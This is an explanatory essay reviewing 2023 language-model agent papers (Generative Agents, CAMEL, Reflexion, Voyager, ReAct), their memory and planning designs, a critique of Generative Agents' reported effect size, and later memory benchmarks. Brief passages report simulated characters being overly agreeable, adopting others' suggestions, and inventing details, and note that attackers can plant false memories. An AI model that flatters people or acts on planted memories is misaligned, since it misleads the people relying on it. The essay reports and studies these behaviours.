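# Generative Agents, CAMEL, Reflexion and Voyager: what these language-model agents showed and what they left unmeasured

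## Language-model agents in early 2023

A large language model (LLM) is a neural network that produces text likely to follow the text it is given. An agent is a program that repeatedly gives an LLM a description of its situation, carries out the action the model returns, and feeds back the result. The architecture is everything in that program apart from the model, including the prompts (the texts the program sends to the model), the memory, the control loop and any tools. Between March and May 2023, four research groups reported that they could get new behaviour from existing models by changing the architecture rather than retraining them.

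In *Generative Agents*, released in April, Park, Morris and colleagues (2023) filled a small simulated town with twenty-five characters whose words and actions came from ChatGPT. They claim that the characters behave believably, both individually and as a group. In their best-known example, they gave one character the wish to throw a Valentine's Day party, and other characters passed the invitation on and turned up.

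In March, *CAMEL* (Li, Hammoud and colleagues, 2023) set two chat models talking to each other, one as a user who gives instructions and the other as an assistant who carries them out. A human supplies a rough idea and the two roles, and the models then work without further human input. Li and colleagues claim that human judges and GPT-4 both rated the pair's solutions above a single answer from gpt-3.5-turbo, the model behind ChatGPT.

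In *Reflexion*, also from March, Shinn, Berman and colleagues (2023) had a model write a short lesson after each failed attempt and added that lesson to the prompt for the next one. Their main reported result is 91% on HumanEval, a set of short Python programming exercises, against 80% for GPT-4 without the method.

In May, *VOYAGER* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2023) introduced an agent that plays Minecraft, an open-ended game of mining and crafting. The agent plays by writing small programs and keeping the ones that work. It found 3.3 times as many different items as the earlier methods tested alongside it.

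These scores are out of date as a guide to what agents can do. The research organisation METR rates agents by "time horizon", which its page *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines by how long tasks take a human expert. An agent with a 50% horizon of two hours should succeed about half the time on tasks that take an expert two hours. In March 2026, Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, put Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours on software tasks. The 95% confidence interval was wide, from 5.3 to 66 hours, because METR had few tasks that long. By November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, reported that abilities were still rising and had become harder to measure. Agents now often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. The four papers are still useful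 for their designs, and for the question of which part of each design was responsible for its results.

### How a text predictor becomes an agent

OpenAI trained GPT-4 to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a document, then used human feedback to steer its answers (*GPT-4 Technical Report*, 2023). After both stages, the model still only turns text into more text.

ALFWorld is a text game set in a simulated house, and one of its tasks is to examine a sheet of paper under a desk lamp. To play it, an agent program sends a language model a prompt containing the task, a couple of worked examples and the game's description of the room, which is called the observation. The model continues the text with a line such as "go to coffeetable 1", and the program passes that line to the game as an action. The game returns a result, such as a list of what is on the table. After each step,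 the program adds the action and the result to the end of the prompt and calls the model again. The next line may be "take paper 2".

Yao, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *ReAct*, write the same loop in symbols. With *o* for observations and *a* for actions, the context at step *t* is everything so far:

cₜ = (o₁, a₁, …, oₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁, oₜ)

A policy π(aₜ | cₜ) gives the probability of each possible next action aₜ, given the context cₜ. In an LLM agent, the model supplies the policy, and the architecture determines what goes into the context.

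In the spring of 2023, designers also had to extract actions from a model's ordinary text, by asking for a fixed format and showing examples of it. On 13 June, after all four papers had come out, OpenAI added a built-in way for its models to request a named function (*Function calling and other API updates*, 2023).

### Small windows, no memory, fixed weights

The context window is the maximum amount of text a model can process at once. The standard version of gpt-3.5-turbo had a window of about 4,000 tokens, and OpenAI's *GPT-4* page gives 8,192 tokens for the original GPT-4. OpenAI equated 16,000 tokens with about 20 pages, so these windows held roughly five and ten pages. Instructions, worked examples and the whole history of the task had to fit in that space, and a single ALFWorld task can take even an expert player more than 50 steps.

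No information carries over from one call to the next. If the program leaves an earlier event out of the prompt, the model has no access to it. The model's weights, the numbers set during training, stay the same however many tasks the agent attempts. OpenAI lists among GPT-4's limitations that it "does not learn from experience." Outside researchers couldn't access GPT-4's weights, so Wang and colleagues could only send the model text and read its output.

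Anything an agent of this period "learned" was text or code in a file, which the program pasted into a later prompt. Context windows were small, so the program had to choose what to paste. Generative Agents notes that a character's accumulated experience did not fit in the models' context windows, so its program selected from it. Reflexion used a cruder method and usually kept only the last one to three lessons.

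Generative Agents and Voyager both use embeddings to find the relevant entries in a large store. An embedding is a list of numbers that a separate model computes from a piece of text, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. OpenAI's *Introducing text and code embeddings* (2022) gives the example of "canine companions say", whose embedding is closer to that of "woof" than to that of "meow", although the phrase shares no word with either. Voyager uses OpenAI's text-embedding-ada-002, which produces 1,536 numbers for each text, according to OpenAI's *New and improved embedding model* (2022).

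Cosine similarity measures how close two such lists are. It treats them as arrows and takes the cosine of the angle between them:

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

Here a · b means multiplying the numbers pair by pair and adding the products, and |a| is the length of the arrow. For the lists (3, 4) and (4, 3), the sum is 24 and both lengths are 5, so the similarity is 24/25, or 0.96. The score runs from −1 for opposite directions to 1 for the same direction. An agent program computes an embedding once for each stored entry and another for the present situation, then puts the best-matching entries into the prompt. This finds text on a related subject but doesn't check whether a memory is accurate or a program works.

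### ReAct and AutoGPT

An agent that only issues actions easily loses track of its situation. Yao and colleagues show an agent that needs a pepper shaker, goes to a sink where there isn't one, and keeps acting as if it had found one. In October 2022, they proposed letting the model write down some reasoning between actions. Formally, they expand the set of possible actions A to A ∪ L, where L is the set of all pieces of text. An item from L, which they call a thought, does not change the environment or return an observation. It is only added to the context, where later calls to the model can use it. For example, a thought might be a plan to find the paper first and then look for a lamp on the desks.

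ReAct tested its prompting method on PaLM, a Google model with 540 billion parameters, without changing the model's weights in the main experiments. On 134 ALFWorld games, the best of six ReAct prompts succeeded 71% of the time. The best prompt without thoughts reached 45%, and BUTLER, an earlier system trained on 100,000 expert demonstrations for each type of task, reached 37%. However, the six ReAct prompts averaged 57%, and the worst scored 48%. Their scores varied this much even though the prompts differed only in which two worked examples they contained and in what order.

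ReAct's gains were smaller on question answering and fact-checking. On HotpotQA, where each question needs facts from two or more Wikipedia passages, ReAct could look things up but got only 27.4% exactly right, compared with 29.4% for chain-of-thought, which reasons step by step with no lookup. On FEVER, a fact-checking test, ReAct scored 60.9% and chain-of-thought 56.3%. In a sample of 50 wrong HotpotQA answers from each method, invented facts or reasoning accounted for 56% of chain-of-thought's failures and none of ReAct's. However, reasoning errors, including loops in which the model repeated its earlier thoughts and actions, accounted for 47% of ReAct's failures.

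*On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (2024) disputes the explanation. It attributes the ALFWorld performance to the close similarity between the worked examples and the task, and reports that even substituting synonyms in the examples can lower performance. The wide spread in results across the original six prompts is consistent with this. Similarity alone can't explain the gap between 71% and 45%, because the prompts without thoughts were made from the same examples, but it is a good reason to doubt that the 71% result would carry over to tasks unlike them.

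Reflexion uses ReAct to take actions in the household game and in Wikipedia search, and Voyager's experiments use it as a baseline. Voyager's other main baseline was AutoGPT, an open-source program that the game developer Toran Bruce Richards released on 30 March 2023. The user types in a goal, GPT-4 breaks it into smaller goals, and the program works through them in a ReAct-style loop, with access to the web and to files. AutoGPT became very popular on the code-sharing site GitHub within weeks, but it often repeated steps without making progress, which added to the cost of model calls.

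### Where a better score comes from

An agent's score can rise because of a better model, a better architecture, more informative feedback, or more attempts. Papers about agents usually attribute the gain to the architecture, and the reader has to check that the other three don't explain it.

The model alone can make a large difference. In OpenAI's own tests, GPT-3.5 solved 48.1% of HumanEval and GPT-4 solved 67.0%, both without an agent. A fair test of an architecture therefore keeps the model fixed and compares the new method with a baseline, meaning a simpler or earlier method. Even for the same model, reported baseline scores can differ. OpenAI's 67.0% is for GPT-4 before its tuning on human feedback, while Shinn and colleagues report 80% for GPT-4 on the same benchmark. Reflexion's 91% is 24 points above the first figure and 11 above the second. Minecraft had no suitable baseline, so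 Wang and colleagues adapted ReAct, Reflexion and AutoGPT, which were designed for text tasks, to the game themselves. A method may do worse in a rival's adaptation than in its own setting.

An ablation removes one component and measures how far performance falls. The ReAct prompts without thoughts are a fairly clean ablation, because the model, the games and the worked examples stayed the same. Three of the four 2023 papers use ablations to argue that their components are necessary, but an ablation shows only that a component helps that particular design. A simpler design might have done as well.

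Feedback is harder to judge because its value depends on where it comes from. Oracle feedback is a signal based on the correct answer or the true outcome. When Reflexion retries HotpotQA questions, the program checks each answer against the answer key and passes the result to the agent. A user who needs an agent to find an answer has no answer key. In other settings, such feedback is realistic. A programmer may already have tests for the code they want, and a game reports what a player is carrying.

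Scores also depend on the number of attempts. Pass@1 is the share of problems that a single submitted answer solves, and pass@k is the share that at least one of *k* answers solves. If a model solves a given problem with probability *p* on each independent try, the chance of at least one success in *k* tries is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. A model that solves a problem 30% of the time will therefore get at least one right answer in five tries 83% of the time without any improvement in the model, although someone still has to pick out the right answer from the five.

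Pass@1 counts only submitted answers, so it doesn't measure the work behind each one. Reflexion can report its HumanEval score as pass@1 because its agent checks drafts against tests the model wrote, and the paper rules out rival systems that use the benchmark's own tests. The agent may still write and run several drafts before it submits one, while a plain GPT-4 answer takes a single call.

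## Generative Agents: memory, reflection and planning in a simulated town

Park and colleagues call their town Smallville. It has houses, a college dormitory, a cafe, a bar, a park and a few shops, and looks like a simple video game seen from above. Each of its twenty-five residents starts as one paragraph of text. John Lin's paragraph describes him as a pharmacist who loves to help people, names his wife and son, and lists the neighbours he knows. The program splits the paragraph at the semicolons and stores each piece as one of John's first memories. From then on, gpt-3.5-turbo generates his actions and speech. GPT-4 already existed, but OpenAI let programmers use it only by invitation.

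The program translates between the model's text and the game. It stores the town as a tree, in which a house contains a kitchen and the kitchen contains a stove, and it turns branches of the tree into sentences such as "there is a stove in the kitchen." Each character has a partial copy of the tree that covers only the places the character knows, and this copy can go out of date. When the model writes that John's son Eddy takes a short walk around his workspace, the program prompts it to pick an area of town, then a part of that area, and so on until it reaches the garden of the family's house. Ordinary game code then moves the figure there. The program also uses the model to determine how objects change. If Isabella Rodriguez, who works at the cafe, makes an espresso, the program prompts the model for what happens to the coffee machine, and the machine's status changes from "off" to "brewing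 coffee".

Users can change the status of objects in the town. If a user sets Isabella's stove to "burning", she turns it off and makes breakfast again. Users can also talk to a character as a visitor, or as the character's "inner voice", which the character is more likely to treat as an order. When John's inner voice told him to run for office against his neighbour Sam Moore, he decided to run and told his wife and son.

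### The memory stream

At every step of the game, the program adds what a character can see nearby to that character's memory stream. Most of these observations are trivial. Isabella's might include an empty refrigerator or a customer called Maria Lopez studying for a chemistry test over coffee. Each record has a short description and the times when the program created and last retrieved it.

The memory stream soon grows too long for the prompt. Park and colleagues show that summarising it works badly, so the design depends on how the program selects relevant memories. When they asked Isabella what she was passionate about and gave the model a summary of all her experiences, she answered vaguely about collaborations for events and keeping a cafe clean. When the program instead selected memories relevant to the question, she talked about making people feel welcome and planning events such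 as the Valentine's Day party.

The program gives each memory three scores. The recency score is 0.995ʰ, where *h* is the number of game hours since the program last retrieved the memory. This score takes about 138 hours to halve, so it falls only to 0.79 over a two-day run. Retrieving a memory resets *h* to zero, which makes the memory more likely to be retrieved again.

When the program creates a memory, it asks the model once to rate the memory's importance as a whole number from 1 to 10. The prompt gives brushing teeth as an example of a 1 and a break-up or a college acceptance as examples of a 10. The model gave 2 to cleaning a room and 8 to asking a crush out on a date. The rating never changes afterwards, even if a remark that seemed trivial turns out to matter. There is some evidence that models rate memories much as people do. *Towards the "Digital Me"* (2025) compared GPT-4o's ratings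 of 22 example memories with those of 73 people, and GPT-4o's fell within one standard deviation of the human ratings. But GPT-4o is a newer model, and it had background information about the person whose memories it was rating, while the Smallville prompt contains only the memory.

Relevance is the cosine similarity between the embedding of the memory and the embedding of a query, which describes the present situation or question.

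The three scores have different ranges, so the program rescales each one across all the memories under consideration. The lowest value becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1:

x′ = (x − min) / (max − min)

It then adds them:

score = α₁ · recency + α₂ · importance + α₃ · relevance

Park and colleagues set all three weights α to 1. The program fills the available space in the prompt with the highest-scoring memories.

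### A worked example

Suppose the program is looking for memories that bear on Isabella's party and has only three to choose from. The numbers here are invented.

| Memory | Hours since last retrieval | Recency (scaled) | Importance (scaled) | Similarity (scaled) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maria agreed to help decorate | 20 | 0.905 (0.49) | 7 (1) | 0.85 (1) | 2.49 |
| The refrigerator is empty | 1 | 0.995 (1) | 2 (0) | 0.70 (0) | 1.00 |
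| Sam is running for mayor | 40 | 0.818 (0) | 6 (0.80) | 0.75 (0.33) | 1.13 |

The scaled recency of Maria's offer is (0.905 − 0.818) / (0.995 − 0.818), or about 0.49, and its overall score is easily the highest. If the prompt had room for two memories, it would also include Sam's candidacy, but not the refrigerator, even though that memory is the newest.

Because of the rescaling, a memory's score depends on what else is in the store. If we add a fourth memory, of a break-up, with an importance of 10, a similarity of 0.60 and a last retrieval 30 hours ago, importance now runs from 2 to 10 and similarity from 0.60 to 0.85. The refrigerator's total rises to 1.40 and Sam's candidacy falls to 1.10, so the two swap places although neither memory has changed. This should matter less in a long memory stream, where the extremes move less often, but equal weights don't mean that the three scores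 always have equal influence.

*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a textbook, still teaches this formula as the standard architecture for generative agents, and one of its exercises adds a fourth term for how emotionally charged a memory is, with extra weight for negative memories. According to *Beyond Memory Leaderboards* (2026), most retrieval-based memory systems still use this scheme. Park and colleagues never tested it against a simpler rule, such as taking the newest memories or the most similar ones. *Measure Before You Manage* (2026) adapted it to coding agents and found no significant advantage over simpler rules on eight tasks, although the importance ratings required 285 extra calls to the model.

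### Reflection

Raw observations alone are a poor basis for answering some questions. Park and colleagues asked Klaus Mueller, a simulated sociology student, which of his acquaintances he would choose to spend an hour with. With only observations available, the model picked his dormitory neighbour Wolfgang, whose name came up most often, even though the two only passed each other in the corridor.

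A reflection is a statement more general than an observation. The model writes it, and the program stores it in the memory stream with the observations. The program adds up the importance ratings of recent events and starts a round of reflection once the sum passes 150, which takes 76 events rated 2 or 19 events rated 8. In practice, characters reflected two or three times a day.

In each round, the program shows the model the 100 most recent records and asks for the three most salient high-level questions it can answer from them, such as what topic Klaus is passionate about. The program then uses each question as a query to retrieve matching memories, and asks the model for five insights, each with the numbers of the records that support it. One insight, supported by four records, was that Klaus is dedicated to his research on gentrification. The program saves each insight with links to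 its supporting records.

With reflections in the stream, Klaus chose Maria, who also does research. Later reflections can draw on earlier ones, so the statements form a tree, with observations at the bottom and increasingly abstract claims above them. The links let a reader trace a claim back to its evidence, but the procedure doesn't check whether the evidence supports the claim. A wrong reflection goes into the stream like any other memory and can become evidence for later ones.

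### Planning, reacting and talking

When the program only told the model about Klaus and the time of day and asked what he should do next, he had lunch at 12:00, 12:30 and 1:00, though each answer was reasonable alone. To avoid this, the program makes a plan each morning. It gives the model a description of the character and a summary of the previous day, and the model writes an outline in five to eight parts. Eddy's outline has him going to classes at 10:00 and working on a composition from 1:00 to 5:00. The model then breaks the outline into hours, and the hours into actions of 5 to 15 minutes, such as getting a snack at 4:00 and taking a walk at 4:05. To save calls to the model, the program works out the details only for the near future. Plans also go into the memory stream, so the program can later retrieve what a character meant to do.

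Characters sometimes have to change their plans in response to events. At each step, the program prompts the model to decide whether the character should react to what it has just seen. The prompt includes retrieved memories about the character's relationship with the person it has seen and about what that person is doing. When John comes home early and sees Eddy walking in the garden, the retrieved memories include the facts that Eddy is writing music for a class and likes to walk while he thinks about it. The model suggests that John ask about the composition, and the program then rewrites John's plan from that moment on.

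If the reaction involves another character, the program generates a conversation one line at a time. It writes John's line from John's memories of Eddy, and Eddy's reply from Eddy's memories of John and the conversation so far. The exchange continues until one of them ends it. Both characters store what they heard, which is how news spreads through the town.

Most of these prompts begin with a paragraph describing the character. The name, age and basic traits in it stay the same, but the program regularly rewrites the rest from retrieved memories about the character's core characteristics, current occupation and feelings about recent progress.

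### The interview study

To test the design, Park and colleagues interviewed the characters at the end of a two-day simulation. They wrote 25 questions, five each on self-knowledge, memory, plans, reactions and reflections. They asked characters to introduce themselves and to say who was running for mayor, what they would be doing at a given hour, and what they would do if their breakfast was burning. A typical reflection question was what the character would buy an acquaintance for a birthday.

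Four versions of the system and a human crowdworker answered each question in the voice of the same character. The first version was the full system, the second could not use reflections, the third could use neither reflections nor plans, and the fourth had no access to the memory stream. Park and colleagues regard the fourth version as the previous state of the art. The crowdworker watched a replay of the character's two days and looked through its memories before answering.

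The judges were 100 adults in the US. Each watched a replay of a randomly chosen character's life and could read its whole memory stream. They then saw one question from each category and ranked the five answers to each question from most to least believable. The session took about half an hour, which left little time to check answers against two days of records.

The full system ranked first, followed by the version without reflections, the version with observations only, the crowdworkers, and the version with no memory. Every pair differed significantly in rank (p < 0.001) except the last two.

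The two reduced versions that still had memories used those built up by the full system. Park and colleagues did this because separate simulations would have diverged, making the answers hard to compare. They argue that this makes their estimate conservative, since a character that had lived for two days without reflection or plans would probably have done worse. That is plausible, but the experiment tested only how well each version answered questions about the two simulated days, not how well it would have acted during them.

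The questions also favour the full system because their categories closely match its components. A version with no memory stream, for example, has no record of who is running for mayor. The ablation removed components cumulatively, so no version had reflections without plans.

The crowdworkers are a weak standard. Park and colleagues used them as a check on basic competence and say they do not represent the best that people can do. The first author read each worker's answer to one question and replaced four of the 25 workers. Still, it is odd that people who had watched a character's life did not significantly outscore a model that had no record of it. Some workers may have made little effort, or the judges may have given a lot of credit for fluent, detailed writing, which gpt-3.5-turbo can produce without knowing anything about the character.

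### How large the difference was

Park and colleagues report that the full system beat the version with no memory by an effect size of 8.16, "or eight standard deviations." Their measure, Cohen's *d*, is usually the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation of individual results. In that sense, if answers varied normally, an effect of this size would mean that the weaker version won less than one comparison in a hundred million.

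The figure comes from TrueSkill, a rating system that Microsoft built to match players on Xbox Live. Here the five sources of answers are the players, and each judge's ranking is a match. TrueSkill gives every player a rating μ and a standard deviation σ. Herbrich, Minka and Graepel's *TrueSkill* describes σ as the uncertainty about a player's skill. A separate number, β, measures how much the player's performance varies around that skill from match to match. *Extensions of the TrueSkill Rating System* also treats σ as a measure of the estimate's accuracy, and says that σ shrinks with each match.

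Park and colleagues treated σ, the uncertainty of each rating, as if it were the spread of performances. More judges would have made σ smaller and the effect size larger, even if people's preferences had stayed the same. The published ratings also don't give the reported effect size of 8.16. The ratings differ by 29.89 − 21.21 = 8.68, and their σ values are 0.72 and 0.70. Dividing the difference by the pooled σ gives 12.2, and dividing it by the uncertainty of the difference gives 8.6.

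A win rate is easier to interpret. Under TrueSkill's model, the chance that player 1 beats player 2 is

P = Φ((μ₁ − μ₂) / √(2β² + σ₁² + σ₂²))

where Φ turns a number of standard deviations into a probability using the normal curve. The documentation of the Python package TrueSkill includes the same calculation. Park and colleagues don't report β, so the percentages below assume the default that Herbrich and colleagues give, which is 25/6, or about 4.17. The five ratings average 25.3, close to the default starting value of 25, which fits that assumption but doesn't prove it. For the version with no memory, the calculation is 8.68 / 5.98 = 1.45, and Φ(1.45) is about 93%.

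| Source of the answers | TrueSkill rating | Full system's expected win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 29.89 | – |
| No reflections | 26.88 | 69% |
| No reflections or plans | 25.64 | 76% |
| Crowdworkers | 22.95 | 88% |
| No memory stream | 21.21 | 93% |

These are clear preferences, but far from eight standard deviations. Measured against β, the largest gap is about 2.1.

By the same formula, the version with observations would beat the version with no memory 77% of the time. A version with observations and plans would beat one with observations alone 58% of the time, and adding reflections would produce a version that beat that one 69% of the time. The largest gain therefore came from giving the model any record of the character's life, and plans made little difference to the interviews, although Park and colleagues describe all three components as critical. Plans may well have mattered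 more to behaviour in the town, where Klaus would have eaten lunch three times without them, but the study did not measure that effect.

### Two days in Smallville

The second evaluation let all twenty-five characters interact for two full game days. At the start, only Isabella knew about her Valentine's Day party and only Sam knew that he was running for mayor. When Park and colleagues interviewed everyone at the end, thirteen characters, including Isabella, said they knew about the party, and eight, including Sam, said they knew about the candidacy. The researchers also searched the memory streams for the conversations in which characters had heard the news, and found that none had made up their answers.

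They also asked each character about every other. Two characters counted as connected if each knew of the other, and the density of the network is the share of possible pairs that are connected:

η = 2|E| / (|V|(|V| − 1))

Here |V| is the number of characters and |E| is the number of connected pairs. The 25 characters make 300 possible pairs, so the rise in density from 0.167 to 0.74 means that connected pairs increased from about 50 to 222. Of 453 answers about acquaintances, six (1.3%) were hallucinated, meaning the character's memories did not support them.

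The party took some coordination. Isabella invited people as she met them and spent the afternoon before decorating the cafe with Maria's help. Maria, whose description gave her a secret crush on Klaus, asked him to come with her. Five of the twelve characters who had heard about the party turned up. Of the other seven, three said they were too busy, including a painter preparing a show, and four said they were interested but had made no plan to go.

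This chain of events is impressive for one instruction to one character, but Park and colleagues ran the simulation only once, so it is unclear whether five guests is typical or whether the next party would have had none. They also did not run the town without reflection or planning. Their ablation results apply only to interviews, so it is unknown which parts of the architecture are needed for a party.

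### Errors and cost

The most ordinary failure Park and colleagues report is that an agent didn't retrieve a relevant memory. Rajiv Patel, the painter, said he hadn't followed the election closely, although he had heard about Sam's candidacy. Tom Moreno wasn't sure whether there was a Valentine's Day party, but remembered that he had to talk to Isabella about the election there. The program had retrieved his memory of that plan but not his memory that the party was happening.

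Characters rarely invented whole events, but they added details. Isabella correctly said that Sam was running, then added that he would make an announcement the next day, which nobody had told her. Yuriko Yamamoto said that her neighbour Adam Smith had written *Wealth of Nations*. Retrieval can't prevent these errors, because the false details come from the model's training, not the memory stream.

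Some mistakes concerned places. As characters learned about more of the town, a few began going to the bar for lunch. Others entered shops after closing time, and some walked into an occupied one-person bathroom because the program called it a dorm bathroom, and dorm bathrooms usually hold several people. Park and colleagues think better descriptions of the places would fix many of these mistakes.

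The characters were also too polite and agreeable, which Park and colleagues attributed to the training that makes chat models follow instructions. Mei Lin greeted her husband formally and ended their conversation by telling him it was good talking to him as always. Isabella's neighbours suggested adding a Shakespeare reading and a professional networking event to her party. Neither suited her character, but she rarely refused, and eventually she said she was very interested in literature. The architecture probably makes this worse, because other people's suggestions go into the memory stream, which the program uses to rewrite the character's description.

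The two-day simulation took several days to run and cost thousands of dollars in model calls. Even $2,000 would come to $40 per character per simulated day. Prices and models have changed a great deal since, but the design still needs many calls for each simulated hour to rate the importance of memories, reflect, plan, react and write every line of conversation.

Park and colleagues wrote that the robustness of their agents was "still largely unknown." They had tried one model over two days. They listed untested risks, including that a carefully written conversation could convince a character of something that never happened.

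### Believable or accurate

Animators and game designers have long tried to make characters believable, so that they give an illusion of life. Park and colleagues compare their characters to Disney's and say that describing agents as choosing or going somewhere is only shorthand. Believability is a sensible thing to measure for a game, because a player doesn't need Isabella to run her party as a real cafe worker would.

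Recent evaluations still define believability in much the same way. *Sentipolis* (2026) and *Towards Communication-Efficient Social Intelligence in Language Agents* (2026) both score it with a written rubric that covers whether a character confuses its own identity, repeats others for no reason or is too polite, and whether its behaviour fits its personality. The rubrics now include several of Smallville's faults, but neither compares a character's behaviour with what a real person did. *Simulating Society Requires Simulating Thought* (2025) argues that current benchmarks may reward individually plausible answers and miss contradictions between them.

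Another weakness of interviews is that a character can say one thing and do another. The four characters who told Park and colleagues they were interested in the party, but then didn't go, would have given believable answers the day before. *Do Role-Playing Agents Practice What They Preach?* (2025) measures this gap directly by comparing a role-playing model's predictions of its own behavior in a trust game with its actual behavior.

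The no-shows may be realistic, since people also break promises. Smallville provides no way to check this, because its characters are fictional and nobody knows how many of twelve real neighbours would have come. Later studies did compare simulated people with real ones. Park and colleagues advise designers to use such agents for early prototypes, or for theories that would be difficult or risky to test on people, and never as a substitute for real human input.

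## Later tests of agent memory and of simulated people

Smallville ran for two game days, and its judges rated only how believable the characters were. Some later researchers built benchmarks to test whether an agent can still use stored information after a long series of conversations. Others built agents from interviews or surveys of real people and compared the agents' answers with those people's own.

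### What the memory tests measure

*LongMemEval* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) contains 500 questions about what a user and a chat assistant have told each other. For each question, a model playing the user works the relevant facts into conversations about other things. For example, it might mention that it bought a car last month while asking for help with car insurance. The test then mixes these conversations with unrelated ones. The full history for each question is about 115,000 tokens in the short version of the test and 1.5 million in the long one.

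The questions test five abilities. The simplest is recalling one detail, such as the make of the car. Two others are combining facts from several conversations and working out when something happened. The fourth is handling knowledge updates. If the user says in March that they live in Boston and in June that they have moved to Denver, the system has to answer with Denver. The last is abstention, which 30 of the 500 questions test with a false premise. They might ask for the name of a dog the user never mentioned, and the right answer is that the system doesn't know.

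LoCoMo, another 2024 benchmark, uses long conversations between two fictional speakers. Its ten conversations average about 27 sessions and 16,600 tokens each, according to *AMA* (2026). The benchmark also includes questions about things nobody said, but many papers leave them out. *LycheeMemory V2* (2026) keeps 1,540 of the 1,986 questions, which removes more than a fifth of the test, and *RL-Guided Temporal Localization for Dual-Channel Retrieval in Long-Horizon Agent Memory* (2026) uses the same subset. *Memory is Reconstructed, Not Retrieved* (2026) explains that most of the systems under comparison don't support such questions. Without them, a system that always invents an answer isn't penalized for doing so, although inventing details was one of the main faults of the characters in Smallville.

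*Evaluating Memory in LLM Agents via Incremental Multi-Turn Interactions* (2025) introduced MemoryAgentBench, which puts more weight on information that changes. It tests accurate retrieval, learning from material given during the test, understanding a long text as a whole, and selective forgetting. *Architectural Design, Not Only Model Intelligence, Governs Multi-Agent LLM Performance* (2026) describes selective forgetting as revising a memory after a counterfactual update, a new statement that contradicts the old one. The 2025 paper compared long-context models, retrieval systems and commercial memory agents, and concluded that memory agents still had substantial trouble handling updates and staying consistent over long stretches.

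One weakness of Smallville's memory stream is that the program never deletes outdated memories. If it often looks up an old address, that address keeps a high recency score and can outrank the corrected one.

### Retrieval compared with reading everything

Context windows have grown a great deal since 2023, so a program can often skip retrieval and give the model the whole history. Wu and colleagues tested this approach. GPT-4o answered 87.0% of the questions correctly when it received only the conversations that contained the answer, but 60.6% when it received the full 115,000-token history. Llama 3.1 70B, an open-weight model from Meta, fell from 74.4% to 33.4%. Both prompts contained the relevant text, so the irrelevant text caused the drop.

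This compares against perfect retrieval, which no real program has. Wu and colleagues also tested two commercial assistants that store facts about the user, using 97 questions and histories about a tenth as long.

| System | Model | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Whole history in the prompt | GPT-4o | 91.8% |
| ChatGPT with memory | GPT-4o mini | 71.1% |
| ChatGPT with memory | GPT-4o | 57.7% |
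| Coze with memory | GPT-4o | 33.0% |
| Coze with memory | GPT-3.5-turbo | 24.7% |

For short histories, reading the full history worked far better than using either product's memory. These figures date from August 2024, and the models and products have changed since. *Beyond Recall* (2026) puts the published LongMemEval scores of memory systems at 68% to 85%. Those scores come from different models and versions of the test, so they can't show how much of the improvement came from better memory designs.

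A current model can easily read a whole LoCoMo conversation, which is only about a seventh as long as the short LongMemEval history. A memory system therefore has to be compared with the same model reading the full conversation. *A Simple Yet Strong Baseline for Long-Term Conversational Memory of LLM Agents* (2025) includes that control, along with plain retrieval of 4,096-token chunks and three existing memory systems. Its scores may not be comparable with those of Wu and colleagues, because it grades answers with GPT-4o mini and they use GPT-4o, whose grades agreed with human experts more than 97% of the time.

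### Which parts of a memory design help

Wu and colleagues varied one design choice at a time, which gives some indirect evidence about the Smallville architecture. Storing each exchange separately worked better than storing whole conversations. Reducing the exchanges to short facts about the user lost information and lowered overall accuracy, but it helped with questions that combined several conversations. The best approach kept the original text and used the extracted facts as extra search terms, which improved retrieval by 9.4% and final answers by 5.4%.

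The result suggests that keeping the original observations alongside the reflections was the right choice for Smallville's program. However, an extracted fact only restates something the user said, so the result doesn't show that reflections are correct or useful.

The evidence on recency is less favourable. Wu and colleagues attached dates to stored facts and used a model to work out which period a question was about. With a strong model, this improved retrieval on questions about time by 6.8% to 11.3%. Smallville's recency score can't select memories from a particular period, because it favours recently used ones even when the question is about last spring. These experiments didn't test importance ratings.

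GPT-4o still missed 13% of the questions when it was given exactly the right conversations, so retrieval isn't the only bottleneck. Presenting the retrieved text in a structured format and having the model take notes before answering raised accuracy by as much as 10 points.

Someone in the conversation stated the answer to each of these questions. *MemBench* (Tan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tests factual memory separately from "reflective" memory. *Locomo-Plus* (2026) tests whether a system respects a constraint from an earlier conversation when nobody asks about it directly. As the dialogues got longer, recall of simple facts stayed stable and recall of events scattered over time declined steadily, but performance on these constraints collapsed. A high score on LoCoMo or LongMemEval is therefore weak evidence that an agent will behave consistently with its past.

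### Errors that stay in memory

An error in storage affects every later call, whereas a model that misreads its prompt may read it correctly on the next call. Wu and colleagues found that ChatGPT tended to overwrite important information as a chat went on, and that Coze often failed to record facts the user mentioned indirectly. Even if each rewrite of a memory has only a 2% chance of dropping a given fact, the fact has a 36% chance (0.98⁵⁰) of surviving fifty rewrites.

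False entries in an agent's memory are harder to study than missing ones. LongMemEval uses a history written in advance, so a system never relies on its own earlier wrong answers. *MemoryArena* (2026) notes that most evaluations still test memory over "a fixed history", and instead has agents use what they learned in earlier sessions to complete later tasks.

*Simulating Public Administration Crisis* (2023), which used generative agents to simulate an emergency, lists as limitations that the agents' memory degrades in long runs and that their behaviour may become more uniform, but it doesn't measure how fast either happens. The tests described here show that agents lose and confuse information, but not how quickly a false reflection spreads to a character's later reflections. Attackers can also plant false memories, which is a separate safety problem.

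### Interviews with 1,000 people

Joon Sung Park, who led the work on Generative Agents, later simulated real people without using the memory stream. Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,052 US adults for *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People*. An AI interviewer talked to each person for about two hours, following a script by sociologists and adding its own follow-up questions. It asked first for the person's life story and later about topics such as race and policing. Participants' answers averaged 6,491 words per interview. To create an agent, the program puts the entire transcript into the prompt and tells the model to imitate the person.

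The participants then answered 177 questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes, and 44 questions about personality. They also played five economic games for real money and took part in five psychology experiments. Two weeks later they repeated everything except the interview. The agents answered the same questions.

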